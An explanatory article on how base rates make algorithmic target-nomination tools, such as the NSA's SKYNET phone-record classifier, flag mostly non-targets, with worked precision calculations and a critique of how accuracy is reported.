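# Base rates and false positives in algorithmic target nomination for military strikes

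## How a person or place is nominated as a target

Target nomination is the step in military planning at which an analyst or a computer program proposes a person, vehicle or building for attack, before anyone approves a strike. It is part of targeting, the process by which an armed force decides what to attack and with which weapon. Intelligence analysts long nominated targets by hand, using photographs, intercepted messages and informants. Several armed forces now also use software that searches phone records, drone video and databases for people and things that resemble known targets. The US military used software to help pick targets in the air campaign against Iran that began in February 2026, and journalists have reported that Israel has done so in Gaza. Like analysts, the software makes mistakes. When it wrongly proposes a civilian, whether that person is attacked depends on whether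 anyone notices the error before the strike.

Tools of this sort are decision-support systems, which propose or rank options for a human who formally decides. Autonomous weapons, by contrast, identify, select and attack targets without further human action once someone activates them. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes how errors lead to harm in each. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a fighter, it attacks the civilian unless something intervenes, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to harm only if a person accepts the output and acts on it.

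The line between decision support and an autonomous weapon can depend on a setting. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which an operator engages the target the system has selected, and an automatic mode, in which it fires by itself. An operator in manual mode who approves everything on the screen produces much the same result as the automatic mode. For this reason, Blanchard and Bruun worry about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough independent checking. Diplomats have argued over autonomous weapons at the United Nations for years. Decision support has had comparatively little attention, as Dorsey and Bo (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, although it is the technology armed forces use to build target lists.

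### From intelligence to strike

In American usage, a target is an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary. The Federation of American Scientists, quoting the US military's manual, gives as examples a terrorist group's chief accountant, a mobile radar and a fuel site. By the same logic, a front company that ships weapons for a terrorist network can be a target, but the network itself cannot, because it is the adversary. A nomination in this usage is therefore always a claim about what a person or thing does. NATO defines a target more broadly, as any area, structure, object, person or group against which its forces can use a capability to create an effect.

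Armed forces divide the work differently. The American sequence is the easiest to follow, because many of the manuals are public.

Nomination starts with collecting satellite and drone images, intercepted communications, radar signals, and informants' reports. Software already handles much of this material because there is far more of it than analysts can read or watch. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), the Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, merges these sources into a single picture of the battlefield. The article draws on a Pentagon official speaking at a Palantir conference, so it is good evidence of what the program is for but weaker evidence of how well it works.

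Next, an analyst opens an electronic file on the proposed target and fills it in, following the stages in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016). Basic development establishes that the target exists as a distinct entity. Intermediate development adds enough for other agencies to review it and for staff to put it on a list. Advanced development supplies the minimum that planners need for an attack, including the exact points to hit. A finished file records what the target does for the enemy, why it matters, the sources, the nearest civilian objects and, for a person, a photograph if there is one. Blanchard and Bruun report that software is also used at this step to nominate and rank targets, and Klare describes commanders using it to list targets by category (radar stations, missile batteries, senior commanders) in order of importance.

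Vetting checks whether the intelligence behind a nomination is accurate and current. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, notes that vetting is optional in the US system. Commanders request it mainly when they see a high risk that analysts have misread what a target is. The intelligence agencies could not vet every target, and their findings do not bind the commander. The use of software in vetting is still partly a proposal. The Decoder mentions an automated comparison with public map services, which could flag anomalies for a person to review.

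Staff then validate the target by confirming that it serves the commander's objectives and that an attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when forces may fire. Military lawyers advise during validation, but they judge the case from the information in the file, so legal review can miss errors in it.

The next step is the collateral damage estimate, a forecast of harm to civilians and civilian property near the target. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an analyst draws a circle around the target, at first wide enough to cover the effects of nearly any American conventional weapon, and looks for civilian objects inside it. If there are none, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. If there are some, the analyst tries more specific weapons and methods, such as a fuze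 that delays the explosion until the bomb is underground, each of which shrinks the circle. The analyst estimates the number of dead only at the fifth and last level of this process. If that number exceeds a limit in the rules of engagement, the decision goes up the chain of command. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir application, used by the US Air Force, with optional AI tools that scan data for signs of civilians near a target.

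A commander approves, amends or rejects the resulting list, and forces then attack the approved targets. They are supposed to confirm each target's identity again just before they strike. Software can track the target in the meantime or suggest which unit and munition to use. One Israeli system reportedly alerts its operators when a listed person's phone arrives at a given place.

Damage assessment is the last step, and it may lead to new nominations. According to Klare, Maven can review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff standards divide assessment after an attack into four parts: the damage to the target, the performance of the weapon, the harm to civilians, and whether to strike again. Any of these might turn up evidence that the nomination was wrong, but none is meant to check it. This matters particularly for statistical tools, because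 engineers can correct them only if somebody reports their mistakes.

The full sequence applies to what the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* calls deliberate targeting, where staff have time to put a target into a plan. In dynamic targeting, the target is identified too late to be put into a plan, so the same steps happen quickly. Even the collateral damage estimate can be a spoken judgement by an aircrew or a forward observer. The Joint Chiefs' instruction on collateral damage calls this a degraded mode that creates an opportunity for increased risk.

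### Misidentification and collateral harm

Air strikes kill civilians through either misidentification or collateral harm. In misidentification, the attacker strikes the wrong person or object, such as a civilian instead of a fighter or a home instead of a weapons store. In collateral harm, the attacker strikes a real target and kills civilians nearby. A nomination tool that flags the wrong people causes misidentification, but most formal procedures for protecting civilians deal with collateral harm.

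The American instruction on collateral damage shows the gap plainly. It boils the method down to five questions, which run roughly as follows:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon?
3. Would another weapon or method spare them and still do the job?
4. If not, how many civilians will probably die?
5. Is that excessive for the military advantage, and does a higher commander need to decide?

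Four of the five questions assume that the target is the right one. Only the first is about whether the target has been identified, and the 2015 edition reworded it to make clear that identification is not primarily the estimator's responsibility. The estimator confirms that someone has identified the target, and stops if no one has.

Suppose analysts mistake a taxi driver for a militia commander and plan to bomb his house at night. They might estimate that the strike would also kill four of his family and neighbours, and a senior officer might accept those deaths in order to kill a commander. Their estimate of civilian deaths would leave out the driver, because he is the target. If he were alone on an empty road, the estimate would be low and the strike would look exemplary.

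A footnote to the five questions, attributed to feedback from operations, reads, "most collateral damage incidents result from target misidentification". "Collateral damage" here evidently covers both bystanders and people mistaken for targets. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give no figures and do not explain how the incidents were counted, so the footnote cannot support a percentage. Still, it is an unflattering remark by the institution that runs the strikes, in a manual for its own analysts. It suggests that most of these incidents result from errors made before the collateral damage estimate begins.

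The estimate also assumes that weapons work as designed, and it leaves out secondary explosions and people whose presence nobody could predict, such as pedestrians and people in passing cars. A strike with a low estimate can therefore still kill civilians, even when the target is real.

### A named person, an unnamed person, a building or vehicle

The US standards sort targets into five types: facilities, individuals, equipment, organisations and virtual targets such as websites. A more useful division for understanding how nominations go wrong is between named individuals, unnamed people whom analysts pick out by behaviour, and buildings or vehicles, because the question "is this a real target?" means something different for each.

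When analysts nominate a named individual, they have a name and a claim about that person, for example that he commands a rocket unit. The claim may be false or out of date. Even if it is true, the strike may kill someone else, because analysts often follow a selector, an identifier such as a phone number or SIM card that stands for a person in signals intelligence. Phones change hands, and brothers share them. Analysts therefore have to establish both that the named man is a fighter and that the person the drone is tracking is that man.

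When a person's name is unknown, nomination depends entirely on behaviour. Pattern-of-life analysis judges who someone is, or what a place is for, from observed movements, contacts and habits. A signature strike is an attack on unnamed people whose behaviour matches that expected of fighters. Software can do the matching. Blanchard and Bruun describe systems that flag a person as a potential target when data on his behaviour correlate with data on other suspects. Without a name, analysts cannot look up a record or confirm a role. They can only judge whether the pattern is one that fighters show and other people do not, and a shopkeeper who drives the same road at the same hours may show it too. Mistakes are also hard to discover afterwards, because there is no name to check the body against.

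When the potential target is a building, analysts have to judge what people use it for and whether they still do. Images show walls, roofs and aerials, which are only indirect evidence of use. The U.S. Air Force acknowledges in its doctrine that functional characteristics "most often cannot be directly observed", and that reaching a plausible conclusion about them can involve speculation. Some buildings are used by soldiers and civilians at once, and others change hands without the target file being updated. U.S. rules on outdated information are uneven. An analyst estimating collateral damage from imagery more than 90 days old must tell the commander about the added risk, but in routine planning the graphics in a target file normally need revalidating only every five years. In a crisis, staff are supposed to revalidate the relevant graphics as quickly as possible before operations start.

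Vehicles fall somewhere between buildings and people. Analysts can identify a tank as a military target largely by its shape, but a pickup truck's status depends almost entirely on who is driving and what it is carrying. Because the truck moves, analysts also have to be sure they are still watching the same one.

### What a classifier does

Some nomination software does little more than search a database. An officer requests every radar station and receives a ranked list, and if an entry is wrong, the record is probably wrong. Other tools infer that something is a target when no record identifies it as one. Many of these are classifiers, programs that sort cases into classes such as "military truck" and "other truck".

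A classifier works from features, which are measurable facts about each case. For a truck in an aerial image, these might be its length, outline and engine heat. For a phone, they might include how often it changes location and which numbers it calls. Engineers start with training examples, which are cases people have already labeled positive or negative. They then run a procedure that adjusts the weight on each feature until the program separates the positive examples from the negative ones as well as it can. (Neural networks, which now handle most images, derive their own features from the pixels.) Given a new case, the classifier computes a score that is higher the more the case resembles the positive examples. Somebody also has to choose a threshold, the score above which the tool flags a case.

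The labels on the training examples may be wrong. A photograph of a tank is easy to label correctly. But if the examples are people whom analysts only suspected of being fighters, the resulting tool finds people who resemble suspects, and any errors in the original suspicions carry over into its scores.

Each case that a classifier examines ends in one of four ways.

| | The case is a real target | The case is not a target |
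|---|---|---|
| **The tool flags it** | Correct flag | False positive |
| **The tool does not flag it** | Miss | Correct pass |

The false positive rate is the share of non-targets that the tool wrongly flags, and the miss rate is the share of real targets that it fails to flag. Lowering the threshold reduces the miss rate but raises the false positive rate. In a hypothetical test on 100 military trucks and 100 civilian ones, a tool with its threshold at 0.8 flags 71 of the military trucks and 2 of the civilian ones, so its miss rate is 29% and its false positive rate is 2%. If an officer who wants more targets lowers the threshold to 0.5, the tool flags 93 military trucks and 12 civilian ones. The miss rate falls to 7% and the false positive rate rises from 2% to 12%, although the software is the same in both cases. The person who sets the threshold, often long before any particular strike,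 is deciding how many civilian trucks to put at risk to find one more military truck.

Half the trucks in the test were military, an artificially high share. On a real road the proportion might be one in a thousand, and the same two rates would then produce a list of mostly civilian trucks.

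## Why rare targets produce many false positives

In that hypothetical test, 97% of the trucks that the classifier flagged at a threshold of 0.8 were military. If the same software ran on a road that carries 100,000 trucks a month, 100 of them military, it would again flag 71 military trucks. But it would also flag 2% of the 99,900 civilian trucks, or 1,998, so about 97% of the flagged trucks would be civilian.

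The base rate, the share of real targets among everything the tool examines, fell from one half in the test to one in a thousand on the road. This reduced the precision, the share of flagged cases that are real targets. An officer holding the list needs to know the precision, because it is the chance that any given entry belongs there. A laboratory test gives the right precision only if the test cases have the same mix as the real world, and they seldom do. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022), written at the US Army Research Laboratory, mentions a test set for network break-in detection software in which attacks made up 40% of the data, far more than on any working network.

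### A million adults and a thousand fighters

Suppose an armed force runs a classifier over the phone records of 1,000,000 adults, of whom 1,000 are fighters. It misses 10% of the fighters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. These numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to real ones.

| | Fighters | Non-fighters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| **Not flagged** | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
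| **Total** | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The precision is 900 divided by 10,890, or about 8%. Roughly eleven of every twelve people on the list are not fighters.

To do the same sum for any tool, write b for the base rate, m for the miss rate and f for the false positive rate, each as a fraction. Then:

precision = b(1 − m) ÷ [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

The numerator is the share of the whole population that the tool flags correctly, here 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009. The denominator adds the share it flags wrongly, 0.999 × 0.01 = 0.00999. This is a form of Bayes' rule. Testing the classifier measures how likely a fighter is to be flagged (90%), and Bayes' rule converts that into how likely a flagged person is to be a fighter (8%). Inferring guilt from a tiny false positive rate is a related mistake called the prosecutor's fallacy.

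If there were 50,000 fighters instead and the tool's error rates stayed the same, it would flag 45,000 fighters and 9,500 others, a precision of about 83%. Fighters would make up a much larger share of the list, but it would still contain almost as many non-fighters as before.

### An old mistake

People get this calculation wrong even when they have all the numbers. In a study by David Eddy, physicians read that 1% of women in a screening programme have breast cancer, that a mammogram detects 80% of cancers, and that it gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. Most of them put the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer at 70% to 80%. The correct answer is 7.8%, as Binder, Krauss and colleagues (2018) explain in *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case*. Psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect, or the base-rate fallacy. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky concluded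 that man as a judge of evidence "is not Bayesian at all" (quoted in *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*).

Training does not reliably prevent this error. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) reports a study in which 30 physicians and 56 students answered eight problems of this kind. Depending on the problem, 65% to 93% of them answered wrongly. On a score that combined correctness with confidence, the physicians did not do significantly better than the students, though senior physicians did better than junior ones. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with decades of other studies. Stating the problem in counts of people instead of percentages helps somewhat. Binder and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 35 papers in which 4% of answers were correct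 with percentages and 24% with counts.

The same arithmetic applies to programs that monitor computer networks for intruders. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a small installation that logs a million records a day, 20 of which come from break-ins. Even a detector that caught every break-in would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would care about the alarms. More than twenty years later, Erbacher found that most published intrusion detectors still had false positive rates around 1 in 100, with a rare one reaching 1 in 1,000.

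### What "90% accurate" leaves out

Sellers and users of such tools often quote a single accuracy figure. Without knowing which rate it refers to, nobody can use it to work out how many people the tool wrongly flags. Here is what "90%" could mean for the million adults and thousand fighters.

| If "90%" is the share of... | Then the tool... | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| fighters that it flags | flags 900 fighters | how many others it flags |
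| non-fighters that it passes | wrongly flags 99,900 people | how many fighters it finds |
| all people that it sorts correctly | makes 100,000 errors | which kind of errors |
| flagged people who are fighters | makes one wrong flag for every nine right ones | how many fighters it misses |

Suppose a tool screens one million people, 1,000 of whom are fighters, and correctly flags 900 of them. If "90% accurate" means that the tool clears 90% of the people who are not fighters, it also wrongly flags 99,900 people. If it means that 90% of the people flagged are fighters, the tool wrongly flags only 100. Journalists have reported a figure of 90% for Lavender, an Israeli system that scores people in Gaza, and it matters a great deal which of these rates they were reporting.

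The third reading, the textbook definition of accuracy, is nearly useless when targets are rare. The classifier in the worked case sorts 989,910 of the million people correctly, so it is 99% accurate, but its precision is 8%. A program that flagged nobody would be 99.9% accurate. Erbacher raises this objection in network security, where traffic correctly passed as harmless vastly outnumbers everything else and has no value to the defender. More technical terms are also used inconsistently. He found papers that used "false alarm rate" for the false positive rate, for the miss rate, for the average of those two, and for the share of alarms that are false. One review compared several of these directly, as if they were the same measurement.

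### How low the false positive rate has to go

If a commander wants 90% precision in a population of one million that includes 1,000 fighters, a tool that finds 900 of them can wrongly flag only 100 of the 999,000 non-fighters. That is a false positive rate of about 0.01%, a hundredth of the tool's current 1%. Finding all 1,000 fighters without lowering the false positive rate would raise precision only from 8.3% to 9.1%.

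A false positive rate of one in ten thousand is also difficult to verify. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher, testers would need to run the tool on about 30,000 known non-fighters and see no wrong flags. Identifying that many with certainty is hard in a war zone. Leaked slides about SKYNET, an American program that scored phone records in Pakistan, give false positive rates of a fraction of a percent at a setting that misses half the people it is meant to find.

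The US military had this problem with its Patriot missile defense system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot batteries faced nine ballistic missiles among some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. They fired on all nine missiles, and in two other incidents they fired on coalition aircraft that had been misclassified as missiles, killing three crew members. The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory committee to the Pentagon, put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1. It reasoned that 60 batteries had millions of chances to make a mistake, so "even very-low-probability failures" could kill friendly crews. If those were the only engagements, the false positive rate was about 1 in 20,000 flights, but two of the eleven objects that Patriots fired on were friendly. The board also found other causes. The system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly,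 and operators had learned to trust largely automatic software designed for heavy missile attacks.

Raising the threshold also lowers the false positive rate, but it makes the system miss more fighters. The rates below are invented too, but the pattern is typical.

| Threshold | Miss rate | False positive rate | Fighters flagged | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3% | 5% | 970 | 49,950 | 2% |
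| As in the worked case | 10% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| High | 40% | 0.1% | 600 | 999 | 38% |
| Very high | 80% | 0.002% | 200 | 20 | 91% |

A commander can have 90% precision here if he accepts a list with only a fifth of the fighters on it. In war, the pressure is usually for longer lists. Going from the worked case to the low threshold adds 70 fighters and 39,960 other people, or about 570 non-fighters for each extra fighter. The last names added are therefore less likely to be fighters than the list's average precision suggests.

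A system that requires many suspicious signs before flagging someone can still flag many innocent people if it tracks enough signs. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025), a mathematical paper on screening whole populations, gives an example in which a system tracks 1,000 signs, such as places visited, payments and calls, and an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each one. The chance of matching 15 particular signs is one in tens of decillions, but the system flags anyone who matches at least 15 of the 1,000. The chance of that is 0.0226%, or about 226 innocent people in a city of a million. Tracking more signs increases the number of false flags unless the threshold also rises. With 2,000 signs and the same threshold of 15, the system would flag about 83,000 innocent people. The model treats the signs as independent and has not been checked against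 any real surveillance system. Real signs overlap, which Pollanen estimates would raise the number of false flags further.

### A second test

Few analysts would defend a strike based on a single score, and more evidence can greatly improve precision. Suppose everyone the phone classifier flags is then checked against drone video, and that this check has the same error rates among them, missing 10% of fighters and wrongly flagging 1% of others. It flags 810 of the 900 fighters and about 100 of the 9,990 others. Precision rises from 8% to 89%, but the two checks together miss 19% of all fighters, up from 10% with the phone classifier alone.

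That result depends on the two tests being independent, meaning that a non-fighter whom the phone classifier wrongly flagged is no more likely than any other non-fighter to look suspicious on video. Often he is more likely to, because the same behavior affects both tests. A delivery driver's job takes him to many houses at odd hours, which makes him look strange both in his phone records and from the air.

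*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) looked at patients in Oxford who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. Of 1,299 people without cancer, 129 had a false positive the first time, and 63 of those had another the second time. If the errors had been independent, about 11 would have done so. If the same proportion, roughly half, held in the worked case, a second test would leave about 4,900 non-fighters on the list beside the 810 fighters, a precision of 14%. The stool test provides no evidence about phone or drone data, and the overlap in errors for a military tool could be larger or smaller. At the extreme, running the same program on the same records again produces the same list, and the precision stays at 8%.

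Balayla (2022), in *Bayesian updating and sequential testing*, a medical paper that derives the formula for repeated tests, recommends following a positive result with a different kind of test for this reason. Different software is not necessarily a different kind of test, though. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 of the text-generating programs behind chatbots on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance, and more accurate models had more similar mistakes. A majority vote among models can also be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), a vote of 15 models got 84% of the questions right, while the best one got 91%. Exam questions are very different from targeting, but the problem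 probably carries over, because programs that learn from similar material tend to make similar mistakes.

The same caution applies to human review, which acts as a second test, but a weak one if the reviewer sees only the data that produced the flag.

### Odds, and a smaller haystack

Bayes' rule is easier to use for several pieces of evidence when it is written in odds. Odds compare the number of fighters with the number of non-fighters, so 1,000 fighters in a million people is 1 to 999. The rule then reads:

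odds after a flag = odds before the flag × (1 − m) ÷ f

The multiplier, (1 − m) ÷ f, is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the tool is to flag a fighter than a non-fighter. In the worked case it is 0.9 ÷ 0.01 = 90. A flag is therefore strong evidence, but it raises the odds that a person is a fighter only from 1:999 to 90:999, which is again 8%. A second, independent flag multiplies the odds by another 90, giving 8,100:999, or 89%. Two flags fall just short of 90% precision, which requires odds of 9:1 and so a multiplier of 8,991.

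The other way to raise precision is to run the tool on a smaller group in which fighters are more common. Suppose informants report that most of the fighters live in one district, and analysts run the tool only on its 100,000 adults, 800 of whom are fighters. It flags 720 fighters and 992 others, a precision of 42%. If further reports narrow the search to 10,000 people, 600 of whom are fighters, the tool flags 540 fighters and 94 others, and precision rises to 85%. However, the narrower search excludes 400 fighters who are outside that group.

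Narrowing the search to one district works like another test. The district is home to 80% of the fighters and about 10% of everyone else, a likelihood ratio of 8, so the odds that a person there is a fighter are 8 times the odds in the whole population. Pollanen rearranges the precision formula to find the largest population a tool can handle at a chosen precision. A tool that finds 900 fighters and has a 1% false positive rate can reach 90% precision only if the pool contains no more than 10,000 non-fighters.

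### Do armed forces really search blindly?

Officers who use these tools can fairly object that no competent headquarters scores a million people at random and attacks those at the top. Analysts begin with captured documents, informants, known phone numbers and places from which someone has fired rockets. On this view, the one-in-a-thousand base rate is unrealistically low, and the real one may be closer to 5%, at which 83% of the people the same tool flags are real targets.

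Medical testing partly supports the reply. Balayla notes that doctors mostly test people they already suspect are ill, so the right starting point is the strength of that suspicion rather than the national rate of illness. Hefter and colleagues cite figures from Germany's public health institute for a rapid coronavirus test that detects 80% of infections and wrongly flags 2% of healthy people. The share of positive results that are correct is 2% when 5 people in 10,000 are infected and almost 82% when one in ten is.

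So the objection holds if analysts narrowed the pool first, using evidence that the tool does not also use. They can easily reuse the same evidence without noticing. Suppose analysts chose the 10,000 people because each had phoned someone on a watchlist, and the classifier also scores people by whom they phone. This counts the same calls twice. The 9,400 non-fighters in the pool are then relatives, shopkeepers and drivers whose records look more suspicious than average, so the 1% false positive rate, which came from the general population, does not apply to them. If the rate in this group is 10%, the tool wrongly flags 940 people, and its precision is 36% instead of 85%.

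Heavier surveillance can also raise the false positive rate. Pollanen compares two neighbourhoods of 100,000 innocent people under a system that checks 100 signs and flags anyone who matches at least three. Each sign has a 0.5% chance of matching an innocent person in the first neighbourhood and a 2% chance in the second, where data collection is heavier. The system wrongly flags about 1,400 people in the first and 32,300 in the second. An armed force collects the most data where it expects fighters, so the districts with the highest base rates may also have the highest false positive rates.

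European law on air travel relies on similar safeguards. Authorities run the booking records of passengers entering or leaving the European Union through software that looks for terrorists and serious criminals. They may screen flights within the Union only on selected routes, unless there is a real terrorist threat. An official must check every match. In *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, Wernick, Medlar and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that a system with 99.9% accuracy would produce 500,000 false positives a year. They criticize both the legislation and the EU's highest court for ignoring the base rate and trusting officials to catch the errors.

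A higher base rate raises the percentage of flagged people who are fighters, but it only slightly reduces the number of civilians wrongly flagged. With 50,000 fighters in the million, the tool wrongly flags 9,500 people, compared with 9,990 when there are 1,000 fighters. Examining fewer people reduces that number much more, to 94 in the pool of 10,000 if the 1% rate holds.

A high base rate also falls as a force kills or captures fighters. Suppose the force has killed or captured 45,000 of the 50,000 fighters and runs the same tool again to find the rest. The tool flags 4,500 fighters and, as before, about 9,500 other people. Precision has dropped from 83% to 32%, although the software has not changed. A commander who wants a list as long as the first one also has to lower the threshold, which reduces precision further.

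The base rate is usually unknown. Armed groups do not publish membership figures, and outside estimates of their size can differ several times over. If between 10,000 and 50,000 of the million people are fighters, the hypothetical tool's precision is between 48% and 83%. Precision also depends on who counts as a target. If the army counts the group's clerks and police officers along with its fighters, the base rate rises and the same list of names becomes more precise on paper.

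## SKYNET: scoring phone records to find couriers

Outsiders can seldom do this arithmetic for a real tool, because armed forces and intelligence agencies rarely publish its error rates or the size of the population it searches. SKYNET, a program at the US National Security Agency (NSA), is a partial exception. Its analysts searched Pakistani phone records for people whose movements and calls resembled those of Al Qaeda couriers. Couriers were worth finding because they led to other people, and the CIA found Osama bin Laden's hiding place by tracking one. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked two slide presentations about the program, which The Intercept (2015) published. The more technical one, the NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), dates from June 2012 and includes a table of measured error rates. It is first-hand evidence of what the analysts tried and how they measured their accuracy, but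 it doesn't cover what the agency did with the results.

### The experiment

The analysts asked whether, starting from "a handful of courier selectors", they could find other phones used in a similar way. They used only metadata, which shows which phones connected, when and where, but not what was said. They scored every selector seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan, about 55 million. They avoided call chaining, which starts from a known suspect's number and follows the people he phones. Because they applied no other filter beforehand, this was close to the blind search that officers say no competent headquarters would run, though the analysts ran it as an experiment.

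NSA analysts computed 80 features for each selector, covering travel, contacts and daily routine. One was the number of different network cells a phone had used, and by that measure the couriers travelled more than typical Pakistani users. According to a second NSA presentation, published by The Intercept as *SKYNET* (2015), analysts also looked for phones that only received calls, phones that were often switched off, frequent swapping of SIM cards or handsets, overnight trips, and visits to airports. They also wanted to know who had travelled from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back in the past month, and whom the traveller called on arrival.

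The analysts had only seven pairs, each made up of a phone number and a SIM card's identity number, linked to couriers for Al Qaeda's senior leadership. To test a method, they trained it on six pairs and checked how highly it scored the seventh, repeating this until each pair had been held out once. For comparison, they drew 100,000 Pakistani selectors at random and assumed that none belonged to a courier. This assumption introduced little error, because if couriers held 1,000 of the 55 million selectors, a random 100,000 would include about two of theirs.

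The first method averaged the known couriers' features into a single typical courier, called a centroid, and scored everyone else by how close they came to it. In early trials its equal error rate, the value at which the miss rate and the false positive rate are the same, was 10% to 20%. The method did much worse once the analysts restricted the innocent group to phones seen in Pakistan and never outside the region, presumably because the couriers had been easier to tell apart from a more mixed group.

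They then tried a random forest, which worked far better. It combines the results of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. Finally, they added training examples by searching a database of intelligence reports for the word "courier", extracting the mobile numbers and keeping those with "interesting" travel patterns. Nobody had established that these phones belonged to couriers. The classifier also uses travel patterns, so some of its agreement with these examples came from how the analysts chose them.

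These results are from the NSA table. The false positive rate and the rank come from the tests on 100,000 random selectors, and the last two columns come from the run on all 55 million.

| Training examples | Method | False positive rate at a 50% miss rate | Mean reciprocal rank | Already tasked, top 500 | Already tasked, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random guessing | 50% | 1/23,000 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
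| Known couriers | Centroid, all features | 20% | 1/18,000 | – | – |
| Known couriers | Centroid, outgoing features | 43% | 1/27,000 | – | – |
| Known couriers | Random forest, outgoing features | 0.18% | 1/9.9 | 5 | 1 |
| Known couriers plus selectors from reports | Random forest, outgoing features | 0.008% | 1/14 | 21 | 6 |

The two good results depend on very few phones. A rate of 0.18% among 100,000 selectors is 180 phones, and 0.008% is eight. The 50% miss rate is even less certain, because it depends on how three or four of seven courier phones ranked. If a tool finds four of seven, the usual 95% confidence interval for the share it would find in general runs from 18% to 90%.

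The mean reciprocal rank is the average of one divided by each hidden courier's place in the ranking, so a perfect score is 1. It got slightly worse when the analysts added the extra examples, even though the false positive rate fell. In their closing slide, they put the 0.008% false positive rate beside a mean reciprocal rank of about 1/10, but the 1/10 came from the version without the extra examples.

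### What "tasked" proves

A tasked selector is one that the NSA had already put under surveillance. Of the 500 highest scorers in the full population, 21 were tasked, compared with the 0.64 expected by chance, and the analysts took this as a sign that they were "on the right track". The top 100 included six, against an expected 0.13, a 46-fold improvement. The ranking was clearly better than chance at finding phones the agency had already chosen to watch.

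Those phones did not necessarily belong to couriers. An expected 0.64 in 500 means that about one selector in 800 was tasked, or some 70,000 of the 55 million, so phones must have been tasked for many different reasons. In the visible part of the list, The Intercept found people supposedly affiliated with Al Qaeda and the Taliban, but also members of Pakistan's intelligence service and someone described only as a "Sikh Extremist".

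The other 479 selectors in the top 500 were not under surveillance. Some may have been couriers the analysts hoped to find, and others may have belonged to truck drivers or travelling salesmen. The analysts reported finding many unmonitored selectors with interesting travel patterns, but did not say whether anyone had followed them up.

The extra training examples were phone numbers from intelligence reports about couriers, and those numbers were likely to be tasked already. A random forest tends to score its own training examples highly, and the analysts did not mention removing these numbers before they ranked the 55 million. If they left them in, that could explain part of the jump from five tasked selectors to 21 when they added the new examples.

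### The bureau chief

One slide identifies the highest-scoring selector that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore as probably belonging to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's longtime Islamabad bureau chief. The selector's score was not necessarily the highest of all 55 million. The analysts labelled him a member of Al Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, gave his terrorism watch list number, and noted that he worked for Al Jazeera.

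Zaidan denied belonging to either group. He had interviewed bin Laden several times and received his taped messages, which would explain much of the travel that looked suspicious. Letters found in bin Laden's house after his death also suggest that Zaidan was an outsider. In them, bin Laden discussed how to influence a documentary Zaidan was making without seeming to interfere, and worried that Zaidan might be under surveillance without knowing it. The NSA presented no evidence for its label and declined to explain it. Because Zaidan already had a watch-list number, The Intercept inferred that the government had a file on him before SKYNET scored him.

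If the letters are accurate, the analysts presented a false positive as a success. The result could still be useful for surveillance, because a reporter who meets bin Laden is a good lead to him even if the reporter belongs to no group. But he would be a civilian, so choosing him as a strike target would be a fatal error. Zaidan saw the danger. "If you are Al Qaeda, it means they can eliminate you," he told The Intercept about a week after the slides came out.

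### The numbers on 55 million phones

With 55 million selectors, a false positive rate of 0.18% produces about 99,000 false alarms, and a rate of 0.008% produces about 4,400. The analysts did not estimate how many couriers there were, so the table below covers three possible numbers, each with the 50% miss rate used in the NSA's test.

| Courier phones among the 55 million | Couriers flagged | Precision at 0.18% | Precision at 0.008% |
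|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5% | 53% |

With 1,000 courier phones, nine out of ten flagged phones would belong to someone else even at the agency's best rate. Most flags would be correct only if there were more than about 8,800 courier phones, which seems a lot for the messengers of a clandestine leadership. The figure of 4,400 false flags is uncertain because it is scaled up from eight phones. Even with the threshold fixed, chance variation in the sample of 100,000 phones means the true figure could be anywhere from about 1,900 to 8,700.

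These totals describe what would happen if someone flagged every phone above the threshold. The analysts instead ranked the phones and looked at the top 500, which limits false positives to 500 but finds fewer couriers.

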